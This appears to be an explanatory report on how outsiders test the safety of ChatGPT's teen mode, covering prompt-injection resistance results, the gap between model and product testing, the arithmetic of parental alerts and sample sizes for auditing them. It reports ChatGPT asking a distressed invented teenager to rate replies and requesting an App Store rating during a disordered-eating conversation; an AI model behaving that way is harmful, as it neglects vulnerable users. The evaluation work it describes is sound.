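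Results for Astra are weaker evidence about the October models, even though Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute examined it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted hidden instructions far better than the October models did, so they don't necessarily share its strengths. Another problem is that OpenAI may have fixed old faults in GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 or introduced new ones.

Individual user complaints are useful for discovering failures but almost useless for estimating how common they are. If a billion people each had one conversation a week and one in a million conversations went badly wrong, that would be 1,000 bad conversations a week, more than enough for a news story. A lack of complaints is just as uninformative about some safeguards, because a parent who never receives an alert, for example, usually doesn't know there was anything to report.

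### Testing a product and testing a model

OpenAI's content tests leave out the outer safeguards, but the Institute tested ChatGPT as a teenager would use it, including the age check, the interface and the alerts.

Some of its findings could only have come from the live product, because a test that grades only the model's text would miss them. ChatGPT interrupted an invented teenager, who had been sleepless for four days and was describing hearing voices, to ask which of two replies she preferred. It also asked for an App Store rating an hour into a conversation about disordered eating.

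Live tests also avoid some oddities of simulations. OpenAI has reportedly observed that its models sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt-injection attack. But a live tester usually can't tell whether a failure came from the model, its instructions or another system, and OpenAI can replace any of them during the test.

The product's safety can also depend on steps unrelated to the quality of the model's replies. Suppose ChatGPT recognises 80% of teenagers, a quarter of those have a linked parent, and the alert system catches 90% of their serious conversations. Parents would then hear about only 18% of teenagers' serious conversations (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9). Linking may well be the weakest step in practice. The Youth AI Safety Institute warned in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written before it tested the mode, that most families don't understand or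 adopt parental controls.

To test GPT-6 properly in ChatGPT, outsiders would need to see which model version wrote each reply, whether the account was in teen mode and whether its alerts were active. They would also need the August models for comparison and a way to switch individual safeguards on and off. Some of this would require OpenAI's permission, partly because the company might otherwise suspend accounts that keep sending messages about self-harm. The Institute has asked OpenAI for access before and after each release, and for the results of its internal safety assessments.

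A test of the alerts need not be very large. If testers had one clearly serious conversation on each of 59 fully linked accounts and every parent received an alert, they could be 95% confident that the system catches at least 95% of such conversations. Even a few failures would show OpenAI where to look for the fault, if it shared the logs.
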